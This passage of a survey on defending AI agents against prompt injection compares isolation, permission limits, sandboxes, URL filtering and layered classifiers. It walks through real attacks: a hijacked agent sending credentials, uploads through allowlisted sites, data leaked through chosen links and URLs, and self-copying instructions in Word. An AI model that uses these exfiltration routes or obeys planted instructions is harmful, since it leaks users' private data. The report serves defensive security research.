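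As an interim defence, the researchers tried using other models to check the observations. One check compared the vision model's answer with the underlying structure of the web page, and it flagged 6 of 10 imitation notices in a simple kind of advertisement. A stronger setup added a second vision model to examine the screenshot, and it flagged 5 of 10 imitations in a more flexible kind of advertisement that had defeated the first check. The first setup raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks, and the second on 3. An advertisement with specially altered pixels got past both by making the vision model choose the wrong link and give a plausible reason for it.

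These checks are classifiers, so they trade off missed attacks against false alarms. The guarantee therefore covers the plan but not the observations that select its branches.

The possible damage depends on what the user's plan already contains, as Foerster and colleagues' list of attackers' goals makes clear.

| Attacker's goal | What the plan must contain | What the attacker must falsify |
|---|---|---|
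| Send the agent to a hostile site | A search for something predictable, such as a cookie notice | One observation |
| Make the task fail | A search for something on the screen | One observation |
| Redirect a payment or a form | A step that pays or submits, on a site where the agent is logged in | At least two observations that agree with each other |
| Steal data | A step that reads the data and a later one that sends something | Both steps |
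| Add a new kind of action | Impossible with a fixed plan | |

An attacker can therefore waste an agent's time quite easily but needs much more luck to steal money. That is a real improvement on an ordinary agent, where a single planted sentence might be enough for either.

### False summaries and permitted steps

Agents that work only with text have a similar weakness. If the quarantined model summarises ten hotel reviews and one contains a planted recommendation, the summary may repeat it. Policies on sending or paying don't apply, because the assistant has only answered a question.

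One of AgentDojo's travel attacks is meant only to get a certain sentence into the assistant's answer. Xu and colleagues left it out of their attack success rate because their defence doesn't cover it. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers traced one of their two successful attacks to an agent that had quoted hotel reviews word for word. It's fair to exclude such cases from a test of unauthorised actions, but a user who books a bad hotel on false advice still loses money.

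Harm can also come from a combination of steps that the policies allow individually. Suppose one rule lets an assistant save a contract in a folder that only the legal team can open, and another lets it add colleagues to folders. If the assistant takes the name of the colleague to add from notes an attacker has edited, the wrong colleague gets access to the contract, even though neither step broke its rule. To prevent this, someone has to anticipate the combination and write a rule for it.

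The software that enforces the rules can also have faults. Besides the leaks that need unusual programs, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into a piece of text. Programs do this routinely, for instance to put a name into a greeting. A programmer could correct the fault without changing the design, but until then the labels are not fully reliable.

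### Who writes the rules

Foerster and colleagues point out that writing policies takes expertise and that no method exists for deriving them automatically. People also differ in what they want to share, so one set of defaults won't suit everyone.

Progent can have a model write the policies. Xu and colleagues tested this with their 15 models, each writing its own, and attacks succeeded on 14 of them. The policies were also too strict, cutting the share of ordinary tasks completed from 59.4% to 43.8%. Larger models did no better. In the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, because larger models followed injected instructions more often and their policies didn't make up for it. Even the largest was a 32-billion-parameter open model, so leading commercial models may write better policies.

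CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own system, avoids the problem with one general rule that ordinary code applies to every tool. An action goes ahead only if the user's request states each recipient, amount or other value that determines whom or what the action affects. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, a little more than with CaMeL. The address for Bob's document is in the notes rather than in the request, so CapLite would stop and ask the user.

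When an agent asks for approval, the decision goes back to a person, who may be as inattentive as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment. Even very careful people make such mistakes. Willison cites the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged.

An isolated agent can work with fewer approval requests than one that needs approval for every command. The number of requests depends on how much of the user's work involves strangers and unfamiliar files, which could be most of it for an email assistant.

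### How far the guarantee reaches

All these measurements come from benchmarks, which can't show how often employees would override the policies or whether a company would keep paying people to maintain them. There are signs of some commercial interest. Google and Microsoft have published research code for CaMeL and FIDES, and Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, now works at a company called AI Sequrity. He also co-wrote the computer-use study and the study by Peters-Gill and colleagues.

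Garby and colleagues' banking tests, which paired 16 tasks with nine attacks, give a rough idea of how much each part of the guarantee contributes. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed an action that no sensible plan for the user's task would include, so a fixed plan should stop it. In the other 47, the plan already included the kind of action the attacker wanted, such as a payment, and only a rule about the payee could reliably prevent the theft.

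No such rule helps when the user has told the agent to pay whoever is named in the file. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as a limit of every defence that tracks where data came from. The user then relies on a model or classifier to detect that the file looks wrong, or on a cap on how much the agent can pay.

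## Limiting permissions and outbound channels

Containment is the easier of the two architectural options to build because it doesn't need a second model, a custom interpreter or labels on every value. The model may read anything and change its plan as it goes, while ordinary code outside it restricts what its tool calls can do. For example, a cap on payments limits the loss even when a user has told an agent to pay whoever a file names.

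OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, measures containment by an agent's "maximum completed effect," the most serious thing the agent can finish before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. Containment keeps that effect small even if an attacker controls the model completely.

### Bob's document under fixed limits

Suppose the doctored notes contain both the request to mail out the company's contracts and the false address for Bob, and the assistant accepts both.

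| Rule | Contracts go to the attacker | Bob's document goes to the attacker | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant can open only one folder, which holds Bob's document but no contracts | Prevents it | Does not prevent it | Anything in the folder can leak |
| The mail tool delivers only to the user's contacts | Prevents it | Prevents it | Contracts can go to the wrong colleague |
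| The user approves each new recipient | Prevents it if the user notices | Prevents it if the user notices | A careless approval |

The contact list works best here, but only for users who email people they already know. A salesperson's assistant has to email strangers, so its mail tool must accept unfamiliar addresses, and a fixed rule about recipients can't be used to distinguish a new customer from an attacker. The folder limit would still protect the contracts, but the assistant could send Bob's document to the wrong stranger. CaMeL can sometimes catch this because its labels record who may read the document.

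A message to a trusted person can also leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Willison reported in May 2026 that these messages could include images from outside servers, and that when the user opened a message, the request for an image could carry data to an attacker.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Removing one part of the lethal trifecta prevents data theft but not other harm, such as deleted files. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the idea to cover both. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

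- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three, as Bob's assistant does, should not work on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to find another reliable check.

Meta uses an email assistant as its example, and its three remedies largely match those the Frontier Model Forum suggests. Meta mainly adds that an assistant without B can run in a test environment with no real data, and that one without C can still write to anyone once a person has checked the draft.

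The choice depends on the agent's job. Meta suggests that a travel assistant keep A and B, because it has to search the web and know the user's details, and ask for confirmation before booking or paying. A research agent that fills in forms on unfamiliar websites keeps A and C but runs in a browser without the user's logins. A coding agent with access to production systems keeps B and C, and a filter admits only material from approved authors.

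An agent can also change its combination during a session. Meta describes one that browses the web and then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any planted instruction stays in its context, but the agent can't send internal data anywhere once it has access to it.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't stop an injection from putting false information in an answer, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has one of the properties. Cline, a coding tool, used an agent to sort bug reports that anyone could submit. The agent could run commands but had no access to the credentials for publishing new versions, so it seemed to have only A and C. According to Willison, the researcher Adnan Khan found that the agent's job shared stored files with another job that did have those credentials. An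 attacker who hijacked the first job could tamper with the files and reach the second. Cline was slow to act on Khan's report, and somebody published an unauthorised version of the product, which installed another program but did nothing worse.

### Privileges that follow the author

David C passes on a rule of thumb that an agent's privileges should match those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant reading email from a stranger, for example, should be able to do only what the stranger could do, which is very little. The rule came out of an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

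The rule's restrictions depend on which text the assistant reads, whereas Meta's rule treats inputs as either trustworthy or not. If Carol can edit the meeting notes but can't open the contracts, the assistant loses access to the contracts once it has read the notes, so a request for them that Carol planted in the notes would fail. But if Carol can open Bob's document, she could still have the assistant send it to the wrong person, which she could also do herself.

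When an agent has read text from several people, the safe choice is to allow only actions that all of them are permitted to take. After a morning of reading a public inbox, an assistant would have almost no permissions left, so in practice it has to start each message with a fresh context. Even then, it couldn't add a meeting requested by a customer to the user's calendar, because the customer has no right to edit that calendar. The developer would have to make an exception, and attackers can exploit each exception.

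The rule also requires the software to identify who wrote a text, and that may not be the person whose account saved the file. In July 2026, Willison described an attack by Håkon Måløy on Copilot in Microsoft Word. Hidden instructions in one document made Copilot copy them into the next document it helped to write, which could infect others in turn. A file from a trusted colleague can therefore contain a stranger's instructions, and Meta's filter on authors can miss them if it checks only who created the file.

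Tim Kellogg's scheme, which Willison has also recommended, classifies tools instead of authors. A developer marks a tool red if it can expose the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can do something critical, and the agent avoids mixing the two. Kellogg used a language model to mark about 200 tools. A rule in ordinary code can therefore depend on labels that a model may have gotten wrong, although a person can check them before any attacker is involved.

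### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the software inside it can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a coding agent needs limits on both files and the network. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any secret it can read. If only the network were limited, the agent could tamper with the system around it and regain network access.

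Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, but blocks network connections by default. The sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's May 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products*. Many commands that would otherwise need a person's judgement can do little damage inside it. The sandbox therefore saved users effort, although containment usually makes a tool less convenient.

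Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for general office work, has stricter limits because its users can't be expected to judge a shell command. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and this machine can access only the folders the user has chosen. The user's passwords and keys are kept outside the machine. A hijacked agent could still ruin the files in those folders, so Cowork also offers a mode in which the agent can edit files but not delete them.

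The virtual machine also prevents a company's own security software from detecting what the agent does inside it. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not live monitoring.

The best evidence for limiting permissions and outbound channels comes from an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026. A researcher emailed a colleague what looked like an ordinary request to run a prompt in Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. The colleague ran it. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeats.

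The instructions came from the user, so training a model to obey users above web pages would not have made it refuse them. An isolated planner would also have treated them as the user's request. Anthropic concludes that only restrictions on the agent's environment could have stopped the theft, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the outgoing connection.

Willison does not trust lists of safe commands at all. He would rather assume that an agent can run anything and use a sandbox to limit what the whole process can reach. Snowflake's Cortex agent let a common command for displaying files run without approval. Its developers had overlooked a way to embed a second command inside the first, and an injection used it to run malicious code.

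### When an approved site works for the attacker

A complete ban on network access would make many agents useless, so developers usually allow a list of approved sites. Cowork's list included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. Researchers at the security company PromptArmor showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's files to that service under the attacker's account. The software allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

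Anthropic concludes that approving a site lets the agent use every function the site offers, including storage that belongs to someone else. It now checks that requests to its service carry the credentials issued for the current session.

Other companies made the same mistake within about two months. Willison reports that Superhuman's email assistant allowed images from a Google address that also hosts forms, so an injection could submit the contents of private emails to the attacker's form. The default list of allowed sites in Google's coding tool, Antigravity, included one where anyone can set up a page and see all the requests it receives.

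According to Anthropic's post, the standard components, such as the virtual machine software, worked well in these products, and the failures were in parts it had built itself, including the filter that let Cowork's files through. Attackers have tested widely used isolation software for years, while the rules for a new agent are usually new code that hasn't had that testing.

### Safe Url

An agent that browses the open web can't work from a short list of sites. It can also leak data without an upload function, because a web address can carry data. When a browser requests a page, the site receives the full address and usually records it. If an injection causes a model to load an address on the attacker's site with the user's phone number added to the end, the attacker can read the number in the site's records. The user may see nothing, especially if the address belongs to an image that loads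 in the background.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why the company did not rely only on a list of reputable sites. Many of these sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link to a trusted site can lead to an attacker's. A strict list would also produce constant warnings, and users would learn to click through them.

OpenAI's defence, Safe Url, checks the exact address an agent is about to load against an index of public web addresses. A separate crawler builds the index without access to anyone's conversations, so an address in it is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, and the agent can load it automatically. If the address isn't in the index, the agent looks for another source or the user sees a warning.

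Some of the addresses it stops are useful. OpenAI gives the example of a link to a car search that already includes the user's location. The link saves some typing, but it also reveals to the car site that the user lives in London. Software can detect this information in the address, but only the user can decide whether the site should have it.

An attacker can still learn something from the agent's choice of public page. If an injection makes the agent choose one of *N* indexed pages according to a secret, each visit reveals up to log₂ *N* bits, or 10 bits for 1,024 pages. A six-digit code contains about 20 bits, so two visits could reveal it, but a page of private text would take hundreds of visits. Safe Url therefore protects long documents much better than short secrets.

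*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, notes that OpenAI acknowledges this leak. Rehberger, who reported the original weakness to OpenAI in 2023, calls the defence a significant improvement and suggests preventing repeat visits to the same address in a session. He worries that some of OpenAI's developers won't know they should use the defence. An earlier version was missing from the company's Mac and iPhone apps.

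### The gap in Claude's web-fetch rule

Anthropic approached the same problem by restricting where an agent could get web addresses. Its developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, stated in early 2026 that Claude could not compose addresses itself and could load only those that the user had supplied or that had appeared in earlier search results or fetched pages. This stops an agent from adding a phone number to an address.

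The last category left a gap, because whoever runs a hostile page chooses the links on it, and the agent could follow them. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site on which the agent's choice of links gradually revealed the user's name, home city and employer (Willison, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had already found the problem internally, and by mid-July it had stopped the tool from following links in pages it had fetched.

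The software applied the published rule correctly to every link, and the rule permitted the theft. If the designers of a deterministic control overlook a case, the control will get that case wrong every time. Anthropic had at least warned in its documentation that some risk remained, and had advised developers to turn the tool off if data theft was a concern.

Closing the gap made the tool less useful, since much research involves following links. Claude can now open a source cited in an article only if the address also appears in a search or the user supplies it. Developers who need more certainty can restrict the tool to particular sites, an option that Willison (2025) called much stronger when the tool was new. According to the documentation, this option also carries a risk, because a site's name may contain a foreign letter that looks identical to an English one.

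### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers a stricter setting for ChatGPT. In February 2026 it launched Lockdown Mode for organisations, and in June it began extending it to personal accounts. The mode deterministically turns off features that an attacker could use to get data out. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page, lists the main losses for users:

- ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, which may be out of date or missing.
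- Deep research and agent mode are off.
- ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, though users can still upload their own.
- Code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor can't use the network.

The mode is meant to stop only the last step of data theft, sending the data out. An injection in an uploaded file or a stored page can still reach the model and distort its answer.

Connected apps are the main exception. On personal accounts, the mode stops apps from accessing outside services live or making changes when this would conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, the administrator decides which apps stay on. OpenAI advises administrators to avoid any app action whose effects an attacker could see. For example, an agent that can comment on a public page can publish secrets there even if it can't browse.

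Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users with personal accounts can also turn it off for a single chat, and a document might persuade them to do so.

### Dividing permissions between two agents

Most of these limits have no published measurement of how many attacks they stop. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested one arrangement on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal assistants. The arrangement gives one agent the untrusted text and another the dangerous tool, so it combines elements of containment and isolation.

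The reading agent can only open the emails and store a summary. The acting agent can send email but sees only the summary. In the full version, the summary also has a fixed format, with separate fields for the sender, subject, main points and requested actions.

The attacks came from a public contest in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Cheng and Tsao ran 22,899 of them against a single agent using GPT-5 mini, then tested the defences with the 649 that succeeded.

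| Arrangement | Successful attacks out of 649 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no defence | 649 | 100% |
| Single agent, fixed format only | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, free-form summary | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, fixed format | 0 | 0% |

Dividing the tools clearly accounts for most of the drop in successful attacks. The format may also have helped, but the last two rows differ by only two successful attacks, and zero successes in 649 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%.

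The 100% baseline exaggerates the improvement. Cheng and Tsao chose these attacks because they had succeeded once, and since a model's output is partly random, some would probably fail against the same agent on a second try.

More importantly, nobody had adapted the attacks to the new design. The contestants wrote them for a single agent running on older models. To work against two agents, an injection has to remain in the summary and then change what the second agent does. Injected material remained in 63.7% of the summaries but had no effect on the acting agent. An attacker who knew the format could write text for the field that lists requested actions. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they did not test this, and the record of other defences against adaptive attacks suggests that more attacks would succeed.

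The test also favoured the defence because the user wanted only a summary of the emails, so the acting agent never had a good reason to send an email. Removing the email tool would also have scored zero. The results don't show how well two agents would cope when the user wants a reply to some emails and the attacker has written one of them.

### Who should get the strict settings

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the mode is for users such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and is "not necessary for most users". Everyone else sees an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features and decides whether to use them.

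Willison (2026) welcomed the mode because it cuts off the outbound channel without relying on a model's judgement. But he added that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, wrote that the mode was not meant for everyone, and that the loss of features was worthwhile for people whose identity, work or data puts them at higher risk.

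The two positions are factually compatible. OpenAI concedes in its announcement that the industry has not yet fully addressed the risks of some network features. The dispute is over who should have to act. An optional setting protects people who know they are targets, but text planted on a popular web page can affect anyone whose agent reads it. That could include an accountant who has a folder of clients' tax returns and may never have heard of prompt injection.

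Strict defaults can also backfire. OpenAI warns companies that controls which obstruct legitimate work may push employees towards tools with less oversight. Someone who can't get current search results from a locked-down assistant may paste private documents into another one.

The case for a strict default is strongest where the limit takes little away from users. Willison wants coding agents to run in a sandbox by default, and the drop in permission prompts in Claude Code suggests that many programmers would prefer this. Anthropic argues that limits should be absolute where users can't judge what they are approving, which is why Cowork's virtual machine is not optional. Lockdown Mode takes away far more, since an assistant without live browsing or deep research can't do much of what people pay for.

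A default could also depend on what is in the conversation. Under Meta's one-way switch, an assistant could browse freely until it opened the user's mail, and would then lose live web access for the rest of the session. Most chats would never trigger the limit. But it would stop the assistant from reading a hotel confirmation and then looking up nearby restaurants for tonight.

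## How layers combine and how practitioners weight them

One product can combine a trained model, a classifier and a limit on permissions, so a company rarely has to choose between them. How well the combination works depends partly on how good each layer is and partly on whether the layers miss the same attacks.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose an agent has a classifier that screens incoming text, a model trained to resist injections, and a second classifier that checks actions. Each alone misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If they fail on exactly the same attacks, 10% get through, the same as with one layer.

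Most real products are probably somewhere in between. The general formula multiplies conditional miss rates:

P(all miss) = P(*A* misses) × P(*B* misses | *A* missed) × P(*C* misses | *A* and *B* missed),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Say the text classifier misses 10% of attacks, the model obeys 60% of those, and the action classifier approves 80% of what the model then tries to do. The result is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 4.8%, which is 48 times the rate for independent layers. The model and the action classifier could still each miss only 10% of all attacks, because they might do very well on those that the text classifier had already stopped.

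A developer therefore can't tell from a layer's score alone how much it adds to the other layers. Measuring that requires testing the layer on attacks that have already passed the others. Such attacks can be scarce, as they were in Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode.

Adding layers also blocks more legitimate tasks. Three filters that each wrongly stop 5% of ordinary tasks will together stop about 14% if their mistakes are independent. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks to test defences, reports results for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which already resisted more than 90% of static attacks. Adding the filter PIGuard cut the success rate of static attacks to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, and the attacks generated by the benchmark still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

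### Why similar layers miss the same attacks

Two layers may miss the same attacks because their developers trained both on the same examples. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may contain one attack many times over. If a company trained both its model and its classifier on such a collection, a different kind of attack could get past both. Layers built from the same base model may also share its tendencies, such as judging a text's source by its style.

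Some attacks fool every reader for the same reason. If an email makes a false claim and nothing available contradicts it, a second model has no more evidence than the first. Even people and classifiers can miss the same attacks. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed.

Fixed rules fail in cases their writers overlooked, regardless of how an attacker words the text. To get past both a model and a rule, an attack has to manipulate the model and also fit a gap in the rule, and most attacks that work on the model won't fit that gap. But an attacker who knows about both layers can design for both, so testing against a fixed list of attacks will make the combination look more effective than it is.

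Layers can also interfere with one another. Willison reports that when Rehberger attacked auto mode, Claude sometimes detected that it had started malicious software and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the command to do so. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) describes a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to OWASP, which publishes widely used rankings of software risks. Fogel said lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier because the commands a hijacked agent needed were already on the list.

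### Tests of layers one at a time and together

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured four layers separately and then together. They built a system of six agents that analyse companies' financial filings, and attacked it through 14 routes, using 50 texts for each. The table groups the routes by where the hostile text enters and gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The last row is calculated from the rows above it.

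| Defence | User's message | Tool results | Messages between agents | Coordinating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Adding signatures and a record of each message's origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Adding a screen on every message between agents | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Adding limits on each agent's tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
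| Adding a monitor for unusual traffic | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four additions | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Prediction if the four were independent | 6.2% | 6.6% | 2.2% | 1.3% |

Each layer helps mainly on one or two routes, so there is good reason to use several. The predicted success rate is the starting rate multiplied by the fraction of attacks that each layer leaves. For the coordinating agent, that is 28% × 18/28 × 22/28 × 16/28 × 4.5/28, or about 1.3%. With the layers combined, attacks on that agent succeeded 3.4% of the time, so some of the layers were probably missing the same attacks. On the other routes, the combination did slightly better than predicted. With only 150 to 200 attacks in each column, a handful of successes could account for any of these gaps.

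Paul and Nandy report that the four layers together cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The 31.2% matches their results by route, but the results for the combined layers average 3.2%, not 4.2%. Some of the combined rates also don't give a whole number of successful attacks, since 1.2% of 200 is 2.4. Averaging over repeated runs could explain this. It is unclear why signatures work so well, since a hijacked agent can presumably still sign its own messages.

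The attacks were easier to stop than a determined attacker's would be, because the researchers refined them against the system prompt but not against the four layers. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better. The models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, are also old. A reduction of roughly 90% against fixed attacks is believable, but it's weak evidence of how well the same layers would protect a current product.

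*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested direct attempts by a user to extract three secrets from the system prompt, and stacked layers did better than any one layer alone. Five defences that depended on a model each leaked secrets within 300 rounds of ten attacks. With all five running together, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something, but only fragments, since the worst scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret counts for 0.30. This was a single run, but it complicates the paper's conclusion that only a fixed output filter holds.

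The filter's record of no leaks in 15,000 attacks is less impressive than it looks. The filter blocks replies that contain the prompt's text, and the researchers counted leaks by searching each reply for the exact secrets or for phrases from the prompt. Both searches could have missed a secret in encoded form.

A new layer helps most when it targets attacks that the others miss. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that when each agent in a group ran its own copy of CaMeL, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, all of them through the handover between agents. Securing the handover brought the rate to zero, though only against static attacks.

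### Google's layers in Chrome

Google announced the defences for its browser agent in December 2025. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes them in some detail. Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, and somebody has hidden an instruction in a product review telling it to open the user's bank account. The layers apply in roughly this order:

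1. Before the agent opens a new site, a gating function decides whether the site is relevant to the task. The full design separates sites the agent may only read from those where it may also click and type. The first release tracked only the second group.
2. The planner, a Gemini model, reads the page. Google has trained it on known attacks and uses spotlighting to make it favour the user's instructions over the page's.
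3. A classifier examines the page at the same time and can stop actions that result from an injection.
4. The planner proposes an action, and a separate Gemini-based model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects it. The critic receives only a description of the action and never the unfiltered page. After repeated rejections, the planner can return control to the user.
5. If the model has composed a web address, ordinary code allows it only if it is a known public address.
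6. Chrome asks the user before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, including banks, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model can't read directly. The agent should also pause before it buys something or sends a message.

The planted instruction would have to pass the relevance check, the critic and the fixed list of sensitive sites. An instruction to buy a similar shirt from a dishonest seller on the same site would fit the user's request much better, so the final confirmation might be the only layer left to stop it.

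Parker writes that the critic draws partly on the dual-model pattern and CaMeL. Unlike the planners in those designs, Chrome's planner reads the page, and Google instead isolates the critic, which checks the planner's decisions. Under this report's definitions, the critic is a classifier that attackers can't address directly, much like the one in auto mode.

The planner and the critic are both Gemini models, and a variant of the critic judges new sites, so all three may share weaknesses. Giving the planner and critic different inputs should reduce the overlap, because text that hijacks the planner doesn't reach the critic. But a hijacked planner still chooses which action the critic sees, and can choose one that looks reasonable.

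Google tests the whole system with automated attacks and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for serious breaches. Parker gives no success rate, and neither does Berschadski (2026) in *Future Mode Part 2*, an August update for business customers. Berschadski adds that an employee's agent can't reach data the employee isn't allowed to see, and that a company's existing rules against leaking data also apply to agents. Berschadski also claims that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", while Parker says more cautiously that the layers make attacks difficult and costly.

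### Microsoft's layers

Microsoft (2025) divides its defences into those that prevent an injection, those that detect it and those that limit its effects. Prevention starts with carefully written system prompts and spotlighting, which Microsoft invented. In one version of spotlighting, software inserts a special character between the words of an outside document, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked that way. Detection relies on Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known attacks in several languages. When it flags something, the application has to block the text or respond in some other way, and the company's security staff can see the alert.

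Google and Microsoft both use spotlighting, even though the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues got past it 99% of the time. Neither company depends on it. Microsoft writes that its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections". Access controls determine which files Copilot can use, and ordinary code blocks known ways of leaking data, such as images from an attacker's server. For some remaining risks, Microsoft relies on the user. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, for example, but the user has to send it.

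In 2025 Microsoft still described information-flow control, the labelling method behind FIDES, as research. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES in May as an experimental feature of its toolkit for building agents. In its example, an agent sorts public bug reports, one of which contains a hidden request to publish a file of secrets. If the agent is fooled into reading the file, its conversation then counts as private, and the software blocks it from posting a public comment without a person's approval.

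If a developer forgets to label a data source, FIDES treats it as trusted and public by default, so the mistake removes the protection without warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled sources should count as untrusted instead. The labels are also coarse, because one untrusted bug report makes the rest of the session untrusted unless the developer removes it.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post from June, argues that "security can't depend solely on probabilistic mitigations". It describes a similar experiment in GitHub's command-line coding agent. The experiment is opt-in and covers only some tools, so Microsoft's strictest layer protects few people so far, and most Copilot users depend on the older layers.

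### Who relies on which layer

The table shows which layer each party relies on when the others fail. Fogel's row gives one contributor's view, not an official OWASP position.

| Who | Layer relied on when others fail | Evidence offered | Product in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | A sandbox, and no access to data or tools that could do harm | Years of published attacks on real products | Any agent, above all coding agents |
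| Rehberger | A sandbox with limited network access and no passwords or keys inside | His own attack on auto mode, which he says works 80% of the time | Coding agents that run unattended |
| David C, for the National Cyber Security Centre | Deterministic safeguards, or no language model at all | How models process text, and the history of SQL injection | Any system built on a language model |
| Designers of CaMeL and FIDES | A separate planner, or labels and policies | Proofs and benchmark tests | Research systems and experimental tools |
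| Anthropic's Claude Code team | A classifier on actions, with human review of high-stakes changes | 720 failed injections, 1,053 paid testers and data from real sessions | Claude Code |
| OpenAI | A check on outgoing data, with the user's consent | Its experience of attacks on ChatGPT, with few figures | ChatGPT and the Atlas browser |
| Google | The critic, limits on sites and user confirmation | Internal automated attacks, with no published success rate | Chrome's agent |
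| Microsoft | Access controls, blocked channels and user consent | Reports of vulnerabilities, and research on FIDES | Copilot and tools for developers |
| Ariel Fogel, OWASP contributor | Live monitoring, automatic containment and short-lived credentials | Attacks that got around approved lists and sandboxes | Agents inside companies |

Almost everyone in this dispute except the Claude Code team names some limit that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, and even that team recommends isolation for users who need a firm boundary. As evidence, Anthropic offers the most measurements and Google hardly any, while the designers of isolation systems offer proofs about particular programs. David C argues from how the technology works, and no benchmark result could completely refute that argument.

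### Why they weight the layers differently

Much of the disagreement comes from who controls the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can retrain their models when they discover a new attack. A small company that rents a model can't, but it can choose what the model is allowed to read and do, and Willison and David C advise it to concentrate on that. Their advice would make sense for such a company even if the best models were much more resistant than they are.

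The expected attacker matters too, since several decent layers may deter a criminal who attacks in bulk but not someone who wants one company's secrets. Anthropic's judgement of auto mode and that of Willison and Rehberger can both be right, because they use different standards. Anthropic mostly compares it with an ordinary user who clicks through prompts, and by that standard it's a clear improvement. Willison and Rehberger compare it with a sandbox and assume an attacker who has studied the product.

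Possible losses differ just as widely. The SC Media commentary *Why regulated industries need architectural defenses against prompt injection* gives the example of companies that file documents with the US financial regulator. They face strict liability for false statements in some filings, so an AI tool's mistake is no excuse. A low average error rate is of little use to such a company if a single error can lead to a lawsuit.

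Agents are more vulnerable to prompt injection on open tasks, where the user leaves more for them to decide. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorted banking tasks by openness and found that attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 66.7% of the most open tasks, 23.2% of those in the middle, and 13.9% of those the user had specified fully. Isolation is also hardest to use on open tasks, so people who build general assistants depend more on training and classifiers, while someone automating one fixed procedure can isolate the planner with little drawback.

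Vendors also risk losing customers when defenses make a product less useful. If Anthropic made Claude Code much stricter by default, some customers would switch to a rival or turn the protection off. The company reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes, though this may be because keener users adopted it sooner. A government agency, by contrast, loses nothing when it recommends against a product. Vendors bear only part of the harm when a customer's data leaks, which gives them a reason to accept more risk than the customer would.

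### Commercial interests and changes of mind

Nearly everyone in the dispute has a commercial interest. Anthropic commissioned the test in which its models beat OpenAI's. Google's August update promotes a paid version of Chrome, and Microsoft sells access to Prompt Shields. Independent sources have commercial ties too. Fogel works for a security company, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* recommends its authors' own product in its abstract, and Willison's post on the lethal trifecta carries an advertisement for an AI code reviewer. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to prefer tests that outsiders can repeat.

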